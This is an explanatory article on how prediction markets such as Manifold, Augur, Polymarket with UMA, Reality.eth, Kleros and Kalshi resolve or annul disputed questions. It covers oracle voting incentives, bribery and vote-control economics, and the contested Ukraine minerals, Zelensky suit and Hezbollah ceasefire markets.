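When a creator resolves a Manifold market as N/A, Manifold undoes every trade in it and takes back the profits of people who had correctly predicted a price movement and sold. The user dreev writes in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that this "invariably surprises people" and argues that creators should use N/A only as a last resort.

One of dreev's reasons is that annulment can be a way to cheat. Imagine that someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens arrive, the creator wins a fortune. If they don't, the creator points out that the wording left open whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials, starts a debate about fairness and gives everyone their money back. The creator can therefore bet without risk against people who have no way to win. This is another question that can never resolve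 No, but here the creator has arranged it on purpose.

According to a commenter on the post, an ordinary trader who notices an ambiguity can try something similar by betting on the interpretation that pays more and planning to demand an N/A if the creator rules the other way. In dreev's view, the norm on Manifold is to ask clarifying questions before betting, and a trader who demands an N/A afterward gives the creator a reason to refuse.

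This is sensible advice, but it asks traders to give away something valuable. Another commenter describes finding a market whose price looks badly wrong under the natural interpretation. The careful thing to do is to ask the creator. But if the creator replies in public that the natural interpretation is correct, someone else will probably see the answer first and take the profit. One trader's solution is to place an initial bet that allows for the chance of having misread the question, and to accept the loss if they did. (Whether a platform should issue a clarification once betting has begun is a separate problem.)

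The post doesn't reject N/A entirely. A creator can announce in advance that a market on Biden against Trump will resolve N/A if either man dies before the election. Similarly, bookmakers commonly cancel bets on a withdrawn horse, because their customers want to bet on which horse is fastest, not on whether a vet will let it run. When Forte was withdrawn on the morning of the 2023 Kentucky Derby, commenters disagreed about whether a market on him winning should resolve No or N/A. If a horse has a 90% chance of running and a 20% chance of winning if it runs, Yes is worth 18 cents if a withdrawal resolves No and 20 cents if it resolves N/A. Either rule is fine if traders know which one applies.

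Announcing the condition isn't enough when the condition depends on the market price. In another example from the post, someone creates a market on whether they would be happy with a virtual reality headset, and plans to resolve it N/A if the market price leads them not to buy one. A trader who is sure they would hate it should bet No. But if the bet pushes the price down far enough, the creator doesn't buy the headset and the trader gets only a refund. Because the trader earns nothing for changing the creator's mind and can still lose money by being wrong, the price stays too high. Resolving to the final market price instead would let someone push the price to 1% and profit.

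For events that partly happened, dreev prefers to resolve to a probability, such as 75% Yes. Each Yes share then pays three quarters of its full value, and traders keep some reward for being closer to the truth. The creator still has to choose the probability, and people can dispute that choice as they can a Yes resolution.

### Markets written to fail

Traders found a way to profit from the other payout rule on Augur, a prediction market that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in July 2018. In Augur's first version, an invalid market paid the same amount for every possible answer. Holders of its token, REP, reported outcomes by staking tokens on them, and they could report that a market was invalid. A market was invalid if it was ambiguous or subjective, or if its outcome wasn't known by the event's end date, according to CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers design flaw attack for Augur prediction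 markets*.

The Next Web (2019) describes a market on the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, at the end of March 2019. Traders could choose $0–100, $100–1,000 or over $1,000. Ether was trading at around $140, so the middle answer looked almost certain. But the market expired at 7:59 p.m. on the last day of the month instead of at midnight, when the end-of-March price would still be unknown. This was grounds for calling the market invalid.

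With three answers, each share of an invalid market pays a third of a dollar. Someone who had bought "over $1,000" for 2 cents would receive 33 cents. Someone who had paid 95 cents for the middle answer would lose 62 cents. If the chance of an invalid report is v, a share of an impossible answer is worth v/3 dollars on average, so buying one at 2 cents is profitable on average if v is more than 6%.

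A Reddit user quoted in CryptoGlobe's *Augur Is Being Gamed by Malicious Actors Placing Bets on Impossible Outcomes* (2019) described how scammers wrote a market with a very subtle mistake in its description, bet on answers that couldn't win, and then staked REP on the market being invalid. The user thought Augur's staking system couldn't stop this because most REP holders didn't take part. Researchers at the crypto exchange Binance, who called this a "design flaw attack", also found low participation on the platform.

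Augur's co-founder Joey Krug called the complaint "kinda fake news", but he conceded in Breaker's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* that the system had a flaw. Honest reporters could apply the rules correctly to a market with the wrong closing time and still hand the money to the person who had planted the mistake.

In Finance Magnates' *Scammers are Exploiting a Massive Flaw on Augur*, Krug proposed letting people trade on whether a market was valid. A scammer would then have to keep buying "invalid" to profit, and the rising price could trigger a warning to other users. Augur's second version, released in 2020, made "Invalid" one of the answers in every market. If reporters choose it, Invalid shares receive the whole payout and the other shares receive nothing. Under this rule, a share of "over $1,000" is worthless whether the market is valid or not.

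The white paper for that version, a revision of *Augur* (2015), also requires anyone who creates a market to post a validity bond, which they lose if the market resolves as invalid. A creator could still plant a mistake and buy Invalid shares before other traders noticed it. But to profit, they would have to make more on the shares than they lost on the bond, and each purchase would raise the price of Invalid shares, which other traders can read as a warning to stay away.

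Trading on invalidity also makes prices easier to read. In the earlier example, Yes would cost 30 cents, No 20 cents and Invalid 50 cents. A reader can see the 50% risk that the question will be annulled, and can divide the price of Yes by the combined price of Yes and No (30/50) to get the 60% chance of Yes if it isn't. Metaculus users improvised something similar with a question on whether the Kyiv question would resolve ambiguously (Metaculus, 2022). Its 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and it resolved Yes.

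### Fairness and missing data

The case for annulment is strongest when careful readers reasonably understood a question in different ways, because recording either answer would add noise to track records meant to measure skill. Resolving a question strictly by its wording can also satisfy nobody. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says it isn't uncommon for a Metaculus question to have an answer most people consider fairly clear but resolve differently on a technicality. The commenter also doubts that many people would write markets if Manifold demanded Metaculus's level of precision.

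But once forecasters know what happened, an annulment helps some of them and hurts others. On Metaculus' Baseline score, a forecaster who said 90% throughout gets −232 if the question resolves No, and an annulment resets this to zero. A forecaster who said 10% throughout loses only 85 points from the annulment. The forecaster who was wrong therefore stands to gain almost three times as much as the one who was right stands to lose, and is likely to argue harder.

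The formula for q leads to a sensible test. In dreev's version, N/A may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under any answer. A typing error in the criteria usually passes this test. The Winograd contest fails it, since the organizers canceled the contest because the programs were too weak. The test is much easier to apply before the outcome is known, which is a good reason for platforms to settle flaws as soon as somebody reports them.

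Annulment can also make forecasts look well calibrated when they don't match how often the events happen. Suppose forecasters give the best report of 60% on 100 questions like the one with a 40% chance of the event. On average, 30 resolve Yes, 20 resolve No and 50 are annulled. Of the 50 that count, 60% resolved Yes, so the forecasters look perfectly calibrated, although only 40 of the 100 events happened. The scores alone can't reveal this error. Someone has to work out what happened in each annulled question, which may be impossible for those that resolved Ambiguous.

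## How does a token vote settle a disputed market?

The blockchain programs that pay out winnings can't look up real-world events, so they need an oracle, a system that reports facts to the blockchain. Polymarket's main oracle is UMA, an optimistic oracle, meaning it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody challenges it in time.

### From proposal to vote

Anyone who disagrees with a proposed answer has about two hours to dispute it by posting a bond equal to the proposer's, usually $750. Someone with $100,000 in the market has much more reason to risk $750 on a dispute than someone with $100 in it.

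After the first dispute, Polymarket starts a new round, with another proposal and another chance to challenge it. Simple mistakes can then be corrected without a vote. If someone disputes the new proposal too, the market goes to UMA's token holders. They can debate the evidence on the chat platform Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. The whole process takes four to six days.

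According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), UMA's voters still receive the first disputed request after the reset, but the new contract that connects Polymarket's markets to UMA ignores their answer as out of date. The market follows the newer round, even if the voters reach a different answer on the older one.

Voters can choose Yes, No, "unknown" or "too early", which means that the answer was proposed too soon. "Unknown" splits the payout 50–50. "Too early" pays nobody and leads to another request for an answer (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". The new contract doesn't limit how often a "too early" result can recur, so a market could in principle stay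 unresolved forever, according to OpenZeppelin.

### Who may propose an answer

UMA's documents describe a narrower rule for who can propose an answer than Polymarket's documentation, which still describes proposing as open to anyone. According to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), premature proposals were easy to make because Polymarket opened a request for an answer as soon as it created a market. On August 6, 2025, token holders approved UMA's *UMIP-189*, a proposal for a "managed" oracle that can restrict proposals to approved addresses.

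To get on the default list, an address must have made at least five proposals in the previous six months, with more than 95% of them correct. Newcomers can build this record on markets that don't use the list. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, manages the list and can change the criteria. An address doesn't need to be on the list to dispute a proposal.

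There were 177 approved addresses in November 2025. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of enforcement. But UMA made this before-and-after comparison itself, and the mix of markets changes from month to month. Polymarket chooses which markets use a list, and Nechepurenko warns that current documentation doesn't prove that any particular past market enforced one.

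The managed oracle also gives power to named organizations, not just token voters. Polymarket and Risk Labs can upgrade its contract if both agree. OpenZeppelin assumes in its audit that everyone with special permissions is honest. It also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve a market if the oracle is blocked. That doesn't mean anyone has done so, but traders have to trust these organizations as well as the voters.

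### How UMA counts the votes

To vote, people must stake their tokens by locking them in UMA's contract. Each person's influence is proportional to the number of tokens they have staked. Voting has two 24-hour stages. In the first, voters submit a hash of their answer, a scrambled code that hides the answer but would expose any later change. In the second, they reveal the answer, and the contract checks it against the hash. If votes were public from the start, late voters could skip the evidence and copy whichever side was ahead. Voters can still announce their intentions on Discord, however.

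An answer needs support from at least 65% of all staked tokens to win. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the documentation for the current voting system, also lists a minimum of 5 million voting tokens, as of the system's 2023 launch. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next round. After four moves, UMA can delete the vote.

A voter who chooses a losing answer or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake, and the voters who chose the winning answer share these penalties in proportion to their stakes. UMA calls the losing voters "wrong", but the contract can only compare each vote with the majority, not with the facts.

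Under the 65% rule, people with just over 35% of the staked tokens can keep any answer from winning, so it is easier to block an answer than to force one through. They may also avoid a penalty, since OpenZeppelin (2022) describes the penalties as applying to requests that the vote resolves.

### Why voters might tell the truth

Consider a voter with 10,000 staked tokens. If they end up in the minority, they lose 10 tokens. If they are in the majority and a quarter of all staked tokens were not, they gain about 3.3 tokens as their share of the penalties. Their payoffs, in tokens, are:

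| | Majority chooses Yes | Majority chooses No |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses Yes | +3.3 | −10 |
| Voter chooses No | −10 | +3.3 |

In this table, a voter does best by predicting what the others will choose, whether or not that is the truth. The case for honest voting therefore depends on the truth being the easiest thing to predict.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. People expect one another to think of it, even though it is no better a meeting place than thousands of others. An answer that stands out in this way is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

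When a question is clear, the truth is a good focal point. If a team won a match 3–1, every voter can look up the score and expect the others to do the same. A voter who wanted to lie would have to guess which false answer the others would choose.

But when voters expect the majority to choose a wrong answer, the payoffs in the same table reward them for choosing it too. Suppose the evidence supports Yes, but a few large holders announce that they will vote No. A small voter who thinks No will win expects to lose 10 tokens by voting Yes and gain 3.3 by voting No. If enough voters reason this way, No wins because they expected it to, and the honest voters lose tokens.

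An ambiguous question can also have more than one focal point. Some voters may expect others to follow the question's exact wording, and some may expect them to follow its apparent purpose. The penalty gives voters a reason to look for the more popular interpretation rather than the better one.

Mint reports that nothing stops token holders from voting on markets they have bet on. A voter might hold a million tokens worth $1 each, along with contracts that will pay $100,000 if the wrong answer wins. If a quarter of the stake is in the minority, this voter ends up about $1,330 worse off on the losing side than on the winning side. Voting for the wrong answer is therefore profitable on average if that vote has more than a 1.3% chance of changing the result. A voter with very few tokens would hardly ever change the result, but someone with 5% of the stake often could.

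### A bribe that may cost nothing

An attacker with no tokens could try to bribe voters to choose the wrong answer. An ordinary bribe is expensive because the attacker has to pay everyone who accepts it. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a cheaper version in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited computer scientist Andrew Miller with the idea.

Suppose the truth is Yes and the attacker wants No. The attacker promises to pay people who vote No, but only if Yes wins. For the voter with 10,000 tokens, a payment of 14 tokens is enough. If that voter chooses No and Yes wins, they lose 10 tokens to the penalty, receive 14 from the attacker, and come out 4 tokens ahead:

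| | Majority chooses Yes | Majority chooses No |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses Yes | +3.3 | −10 |
| Voter chooses No | +4 | +3.3 |

Voting No now pays more whatever the others do. If everyone follows their own interest, No wins unanimously. The condition for the bribe is then not met, so the attacker pays nothing. In Buterin's version, voters in the majority earn P and everyone else earns nothing, so the attacker promises slightly more than P. The name comes from this, since mathematicians often write a very small amount as epsilon.

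The promise has to be credible, so the attacker could deposit the money in a blockchain contract that pays it out automatically. UMA's secret voting wouldn't prevent this because voters reveal their answers before any payment is due. The deposit could also be small. Suppose 20 million tokens are staked and the attack fails with 7 million tokens voting for the attacker's answer, the largest minority that the 65% rule allows. The penalty and the missed reward together come to about 0.154% of each minority voter's stake. The attacker would owe slightly more than this, about 11,000 tokens in total. At $1 per token, a deposit of about $11,000 could put a market worth millions of dollars at risk.

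This argument assumes that voters care only about their payoff from a single vote. Many may prefer to be honest, and large holders also have to consider what a scandal would do to the token's price. A small holder's vote is unlikely to change the result, so they will suffer the same fall in price whether or not they take the bribe. Large holders are therefore probably harder to bribe in this way, although they are also the most able to decide a market in their own favor. Someone who wants the honest answer to win could also bribe voters to support it.

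### What control of the vote has to cost

Small penalties can't protect a large market, so UMA also relies on the value of its token. According to UMA's earlier documentation, buying 51% of the tokens must cost more than an attacker could gain by corrupting the vote. If the amount at risk grew too large, UMA could charge fees and use them to buy tokens, which would raise the token's price.

With the current threshold, an attacker needs 65% of the staked tokens. If S is the number of staked tokens, T the price of each and G the most that an attacker could gain, the condition is

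0.65 × S × T > G.

Before the 2023 upgrade, about 18 to 20 million tokens took part in an average vote, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*. If 20 million tokens are staked, control requires 13 million, which would cost $13 million at an illustrative price of $1 each. An outsider who bought and staked new tokens would need more, because staking them would increase the total. A market in which an attacker could gain $5 million seems safe by this measure.

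The estimate of G should come from open interest, the value of the positions people still hold, not from trading volume. If a contract that pays $1 changes hands ten times, it adds ten trades to the volume but still pays out at most $1. Liu and colleagues describe a March 2025 market on a mineral deal between the US and Ukraine that had about $7 million in trading volume. If G were $7 million and control took 13 million tokens, each token would have to cost at least 54 cents. If traders still held only $2 million in positions, the required price would be 15 cents.

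Even open interest is usually more than one attacker could gain. Once an outcome is clear, contracts on the losing answer may sell for a cent or two, and an attacker who buys them can make almost a dollar on each by reversing the result. But the attacker can buy only as many as other people will sell. Open interest is still a sensible figure for a security test, which should allow for the worst case.

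The cost side of the condition is less reassuring, because a successful attacker keeps the tokens. UMA's penalties go to the losing side, so the attacker even collects a share of them. The real cost is the loss in the tokens' value. If the price falls by a fraction d after the attack, the condition becomes

d × 0.65 × S × T > G.

At $1 per token, a 20% fall costs the attacker $2.6 million, which is less than the $5 million they could gain. The price would have to fall by more than 38% to make the attack unprofitable. UMA's seven-day wait to withdraw staked tokens makes it harder to sell before the price reacts. But an attacker could limit the loss by betting elsewhere that the token would fall, and someone who already owns the tokens doesn't have to buy them.

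The same tokens can also decide several markets in one round. An attacker who held 13 million tokens worth $1 each couldn't profit from corrupting a single $5 million market if they lost all their tokens afterward. If they corrupted four such markets together, they could gain $20 million and lose the same $13 million.

Liu and colleagues checked the condition against historical data, using the open interest in each challenged market, the tokens staked at the time and their market price. The condition failed in 24 of 3,029 markets, where the possible gain was greater than the value of 65% of all staked tokens. An attack on one of these markets could have been profitable even if the attacker had lost every token used in it. Many more markets may have been profitable to attack, since UMA doesn't take a winning attacker's tokens.

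### Other ways to end a dispute

Designers of blockchain prediction markets have disagreed from the start about who should make the final decision on an outcome. Rahman and colleagues trace the disagreement to two proposals from 2014. Truthcoin used a vote with penalties to decide outcomes, while a design from Princeton researchers relied on trusted arbiters. Later systems combine these ideas in different ways.

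| System | Who answers first | What a challenge leads to | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA on Polymarket | A proposer with a bond | A new round, then a vote | Holders of staked UMA tokens |
| Augur | Usually a reporter chosen by the market's creator | Larger and larger bonds | Token holders, through a fork |
| Reality.eth | Anyone with a bond | A bond at least twice as large | An arbitrator named in advance |
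| Kleros | A small, randomly drawn jury | An appeal to a larger jury | The last jury to hear the case |
| Kalshi | Kalshi | Kalshi's own review | Kalshi |

Augur's white paper describes a contest in which challengers stake Augur's token, REP, on a different answer from the one reported. To succeed, a challenge must raise the new answer's total stake to twice that of all the other answers combined. If the first report has a stake of 1, the next bonds are 2, 3, 6, 12 and so on. People who staked on the winning answer take most of the losing stakes, which encourages people to correct false reports.

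If a bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, Augur forks. It splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer, and holders have to move their tokens to one of them and can't move them back. Traders should then avoid the version that recorded a lie, so even attackers who win the contest can end up with nearly worthless tokens. UMA lacks this check. But the check depends on traders recognizing the lie and agreeing on which version to use. A fork also disrupts the whole platform, so Augur can't use it for routine disputes.

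Reality.eth similarly makes each new answer more expensive by requiring a bond at least double the previous one. If nobody responds in time, the latest answer stands. Anyone can also pay to send the question to the arbitrator named by the question's creator, which could be a company, a group of token holders or a court such as Kleros. The bonds reduce the number of cases that reach the arbitrator, but people will only risk them on the truth if they expect the arbitrator to decide honestly.

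Kleros draws jurors at random, and people who stake more tokens are more likely to serve. The jurors have the same reason to match one another as UMA's voters, but an attacker can't know in advance whom to bribe. Either side can pay for an appeal to a jury roughly twice as large. Because the final ruling determines which jurors gain or lose tokens, those on an early jury have to predict what a larger one would decide. Appeals help if larger juries are more accurate, but they don't correct a misunderstanding that all the jurors share.

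Kalshi settles disputed markets itself, so nobody can buy votes or bribe anonymous token holders, and the company can apply the same interpretation to similar markets. Liu and colleagues give this kind of system full marks for preventing manipulation, but they assume the operator is honest. Kalshi's traders at least know which company made the decision and which regulator oversees that company, whereas most UMA voters are anonymous.

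### Putting a reviewer above the vote

When a token vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition. Liu and colleagues point out that this leaves no independent check if someone manipulates the vote. They would keep the vote for routine cases and add a trusted reviewer who rules only on appeals.

Their protocol starts by estimating the most that an attacker could gain from a wrong answer, using the market's open interest. If this gain is π and an attacker needs a fraction α of the voting stake to control the result, the market must have a stake of at least

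r = π / α

behind it before voting begins. For a market with $650,000 in open interest and a threshold of 65%, this is $1 million. An attacker would then need at least 65% of that stake, or $650,000, which is as much as they could gain. If voters don't commit enough stake, the market has to wait for a later round. If it needs more than all the voters have, the reviewer can decide it directly.

Traders receive their payouts as soon as the vote determines the answer, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a further period, during which anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the answer was wrong, the protocol takes the stake that supported it and uses it to compensate the people harmed. The original payout stands. In UMA's system, by contrast, voters lose 0.1% for being in the minority and nothing for being in a dishonest majority.

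The protocol also prevents voters from using the same stake to protect too many markets. It divides each market's required stake among its supporters in proportion to what they committed, then adds up each voter's share across all the markets in the round. Suppose a voter with $1 million is the only supporter of two markets that need $600,000 each. Either market could go ahead alone, but together they need $1.2 million, so one has to wait. Liu and colleagues prove that if every market has enough stake and no voter's total is too high, no group can profit by corrupting one or more markets.

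Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. In the protocol, they share a fixed reward for each market in proportion to their stakes. A voter with stake s, out of a total of W, gains from taking part if their share of the reward R is at least their cost c:

R × s / W ≥ c.

Liu and colleagues estimated how large the reward would have to be by running 1,000 simulations for each market that passed their security test. The historical records don't include what it costs a voter to check a market, so they tried three average costs: 20 cents for a check with help from AI, $1 for about five minutes of a person's time, and $4 for about 20 minutes. For 99% of the markets, the necessary reward was at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. Even the highest is less than the $750 bond that the loser of a UMA dispute would typically forfeit.

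Rewards can be this low partly because one or a few large voters are often enough to supply the required stake. The protocol therefore depends on those few voters being afraid of losing their money, rather than on many people checking the same evidence. The estimates leave out what voters could have earned elsewhere while their stake was locked, so actual rewards might have to be higher.

The proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result in time, and that the reviewer always penalizes the right voters. Without these assumptions, the required stake is too small. If an attacker expects only an 80% chance of losing their stake, the market needs 25% more stake to make the attack unprofitable on average. If the attacker can bribe or control the reviewer, no amount of stake is enough. The protocol therefore still needs a trusted decision-maker, although much less often than a platform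 that decides every market itself.

Liu and colleagues also assume that every disputed market has one correct answer, and that voters who check will find it. Their analysis excludes voters who copy others instead of checking. These assumptions fit most "too early" disputes, where voters only have to check whether the event or deadline has arrived. They don't fit a market whose rules have two reasonable interpretations, and Liu and colleagues say that penalizing voters for a "wrong" answer isn't well defined there. They recommend clearer wording, named sources and timely clarifications, but leave the design of those procedures to others.

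The reviewer could make voting on an ambiguous market riskier for honest people, who could lose their whole commitment if they chose a reasonable interpretation but the reviewer preferred another. Careful voters might stay away unless the reward was much larger. Those who still voted would try to predict the reviewer's interpretation, just as UMA's voters now try to predict the majority's.

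## What was argued in the best-known disputes?

In several disputes that traders still bring up, both sides agreed on most of what had happened but disagreed about whether it met the resolution criteria.

### Had Ukraine agreed to a deal?

In early 2025 the United States was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth, and traders on Polymarket traded about $7 million in a market titled "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" The two governments seemed to have settled on terms in February, but the agreement fell apart, and by the last week of March nobody had signed anything. Malwa (2025) reports in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that Yes rose from 9% on March 24 to 100% a day later, and that the market resolved Yes.

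The Yes side argued that the February agreement had qualified. This argument had some basis, because the title used the word "agrees" rather than "signs". Polymarket also ran a smaller market on whether a deal would come on March 4. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, reproduces that market's rules, which counted any announced deal that "explicitly involves Ukrainian minerals", whether or not it ever took effect. By that standard, a deal that both governments announced and then dropped could count.

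The No side could reply that the two governments had failed to conclude terms, so there was no deal to announce. UMA's voters had taken this view in February, and nothing had happened since to strengthen the case for Yes. The two countries signed a minerals agreement on April 30, a month after the market's deadline.

Astral Codex Ten, drawing on an account by the trader Domer, describes how the voters reversed themselves. A group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were following the vote, then flooded the discussion with calls for Yes. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee appeared and said the answer should be No. Voters had no time to switch, and 99% of the final vote went to Yes. In this account, Polymarket's representatives also changed their opinion to Yes once they saw where the vote was heading. That is hard to reconcile with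 the company's later statement to users that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification".

Many traders blamed one large holder of UMA tokens. In the most widely shared account, this person cast about 5 million tokens, or a quarter of the vote. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) instead names the wallet BornTooLate.eth, which voted Yes and held about 1.3 million tokens. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the vote, 1.3 million were about 6.5%. Both shares are well below the 65% that an answer needs to win, though a large holder could still have influenced the result by leading other voters to expect Yes.

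The sums involved don't clearly suggest an attack either. CoinDesk estimates that the wallet's tokens would have cost over $2 million, while the market's biggest winner made just over $55,000. This gap is only weak evidence against an attack, because the owner didn't buy all the tokens for this vote or lose them in it. The owner had been buying for more than a year and still had the tokens afterward.

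Polymarket refused to give refunds, saying this "wasn't a market failure". The same statement, quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, called the situation unprecedented and said Polymarket had spent the day in "war rooms" with UMA's team to stop it from happening again. UMA's supporters said the oracle had worked as intended. That was true in the sense that the contract counted the votes correctly, but the traders who had bet on No were complaining about the answer.

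### Was it a suit?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky had worn military-style clothes in public. When a reporter at the White House asked in February 2025 why he wasn't wearing a suit, he replied that he would wear a "kostium" after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* explains that this is the Ukrainian word for a suit, but that it can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit. Polymarket opened its first market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit in April, and some traders treated it as a bet on peace.

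The disputed market covered May 22 to June 30. According to Struct, it would resolve Yes if someone photographed or filmed Zelensky "wearing a suit" in that period. The criteria didn't define a suit, and the resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting".

On June 24 Zelensky arrived at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and matching trousers. Most outlets covering his arrival said he wore a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), which argues for the Yes side, counts more than 50 of them and adds that Polymarket had used the word too. The menswear writer Derek Guy told Wired that the outfit was technically a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

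Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, argued for Yes on Discord. He said that under the criteria, voters had to decide whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, not whether it was one, and that the media plainly believed it was.

Traders who held No pointed out that Zelensky had worn the same outfit, or one very like it, in Berlin on May 28, and that UMA had decided in the previous market that it wasn't a suit. People had bet on the new market knowing this. Some No holders also argued that the jacket was more stylized than a suit jacket, and noted that he wore no tie. Others questioned whether there was a consensus at all. The New York Times, for example, called the outfit a "suit" in one article and a "suit jacket" in another. A trader called FantomBets argued that Yes holders had to demonstrate a consensus, and that showing mixed coverage wasn't enough.

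How much weight the May decision deserved depends on the purpose of the reporting clause. If press reports were only evidence about the clothes, similar clothes should get the same answer, however the press described them. But if the press decided what counted as a suit, the same outfit could fall short in May, when few outlets wrote about it, and qualify in June, when many did. Both readings fit the text. Traders could predict the result more easily under the first, while the second gives more weight to the named source.

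Reports disagree about what happened next. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* describes a market that first resolved Yes on July 1 and then flipped to No. Astral Codex Ten has the voters switching sides several times. The vote shares in Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* show neither:

| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of the vote | Share for Yes |
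|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | Too early | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| June 30 | Too early | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| July 4 | No | 93.25% | 5.44% |

"Too early" here meant that Zelensky hadn't worn a suit yet, so in each vote, more than 90% went against counting his NATO outfit as one. The third vote was needed only because, as Polymarket Guide's *The Final Vote* explains, someone proposed an answer at 11:51 p.m. on June 30, about eight minutes before the deadline. UMA judges a proposal by the time it was made, so voters could choose Yes or "too early" but not No, and the market needed another proposal after midnight. The "Yes" of July 1 was probably a proposed answer that somebody then challenged. It was already July 1 in Europe when the late proposal came in.

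The market finally resolved No on July 8, with $242 million in total volume. According to The Defiant, more than 57% of that volume came in the last six days, after the period for wearing a suit had ended. By then, traders were betting on how the vote would go rather than on what Zelensky would wear.

Voters had reason to consider how others would vote, because those in the minority could lose part of their stake. On July 6, UMA.rocks, a service that votes on behalf of people who pool their tokens, announced that it would support a 50–50 payout as a compromise, and the price of Yes rose from about 1 cent to 4 cents. The next day, having learned nothing new about the jacket, it switched to No because it was worried about losing part of its stake.

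Both sides alleged manipulation. Yes holders accused large token holders of voting for their own bets. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, around 30% of the average vote, so even acting together they would have needed many other votes to win with 93%. No holders accused the other side of buying cheap contracts and then running a publicity campaign. According to Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "No" Side*, the largest Yes holder, Insect-Killer, bought contracts at about 2.5 cents each, spending over $330,000 for a potential payout of $13.4 million. That payout was a strong reason to argue for Yes, but an ordinary long-shot bet would look the same, and the trader sold everything on July 5 at a loss of $262,654.

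UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur said there was no evidence of manipulation, and told DL News that manipulation would make the voters' own tokens worthless. Polymarket had agreed with the May decision in a clarification, but some traders disputed its authority to issue one. Polymarket Guide's *Final Reflections* concludes that the process worked, but criticizes Polymarket for not issuing timely clarifications while confusion spread.

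### Was Hezbollah a party to the truce?

On April 16, 2026, Israel and Lebanon announced a ten-day US-brokered ceasefire. Polymarket had a market on whether there would be an "Israel x Hezbollah ceasefire" by April 30. Hezbollah is an armed group and political party based in Lebanon, but it isn't the Lebanese government.

Garrick Wilhelm, a new user from British Columbia, had bet $567 on No because he thought Hezbollah would never agree to a truce. When the announcement came, he read the rules and concluded that he had won, because Israel had reached an agreement with someone other than Hezbollah. The Wall Street Journal reports that he appealed to the token holders without success. Some press coverage supported his reading. Miller (2026), in *Analyzing the Recent Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire and Its Market Impact*, described the truce as excluding Hezbollah. On the day Miller wrote this, traders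 put the chance of Yes at 93.7%.

They had good reasons. Hezbollah was the one fighting Israel, so a ceasefire that didn't apply to it would have stopped very little fighting. People were also used to speaking this way. Newspapers routinely called the November 2024 truce between Israel and Lebanon a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, though Hezbollah didn't sign it.

The answer depends on what makes a group a party to an agreement. An announcement by two governments is probably enough if the group only has to be one of the forces the terms are meant to restrain, but it isn't enough if the group has to accept the terms itself.

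Polymarket's next market was on whether the truce would be extended. According to Accrue's *Israel x Hezbollah Ceasefire extended by...?*, its rules call the April 16 truce an "agreement between Israel and Hezbollah" and define an extension as "mutually agreed". Wilhelm had thought that mutual agreement was missing. Orrery's *Israel x Hezbollah Ceasefire extended by April 26, 2026?* lists the acceptable evidence as either official statements from the Israeli government and Hezbollah or an overwhelming consensus of credible media. A reader who relied on official statements would want one from Hezbollah, but one who relied on the media could accept journalists' name for the truce. Polymarket wrote these rules after the truce, so they show how the company understood the event but couldn't have warned people who had already bet.

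UMA's voters chose Yes with 87% of the tokens. Wilhelm and other losing traders set up a Discord forum called "Whale Eaters" to discuss what they saw as manipulation by large holders. James Fry, a spokesman for UMA's foundation, told the Journal that such complaints came from a small number of traders looking for someone to blame. He said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. A Polymarket spokeswoman defended the vote as a way to avoid giving the decision to any single party.

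### Was Barron Trump involved?

In June 2024, someone launched a crypto token called DJT, Donald Trump's initials, amid rumors that it was an official Trump project. Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive convicted of securities fraud, then claimed he had created it with Trump's youngest son, Barron. Polymarket asked traders whether Barron had been involved. The question was about the past, and a few people presumably knew the answer, but the voters deciding the market's outcome couldn't question them.

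The criteria called for a preponderance of the evidence, a civil law standard that means "more likely than not". Traders holding Yes considered this decisive, arguing that they didn't need proof beyond doubt, that "involved" is a broad word, and that Shkreli claimed direct knowledge. Traders holding No answered that nearly all the evidence traced back to Shkreli, who had a record of deceiving investors and an obvious reason to share the blame for a failed token. Barron Trump hadn't confirmed the story.

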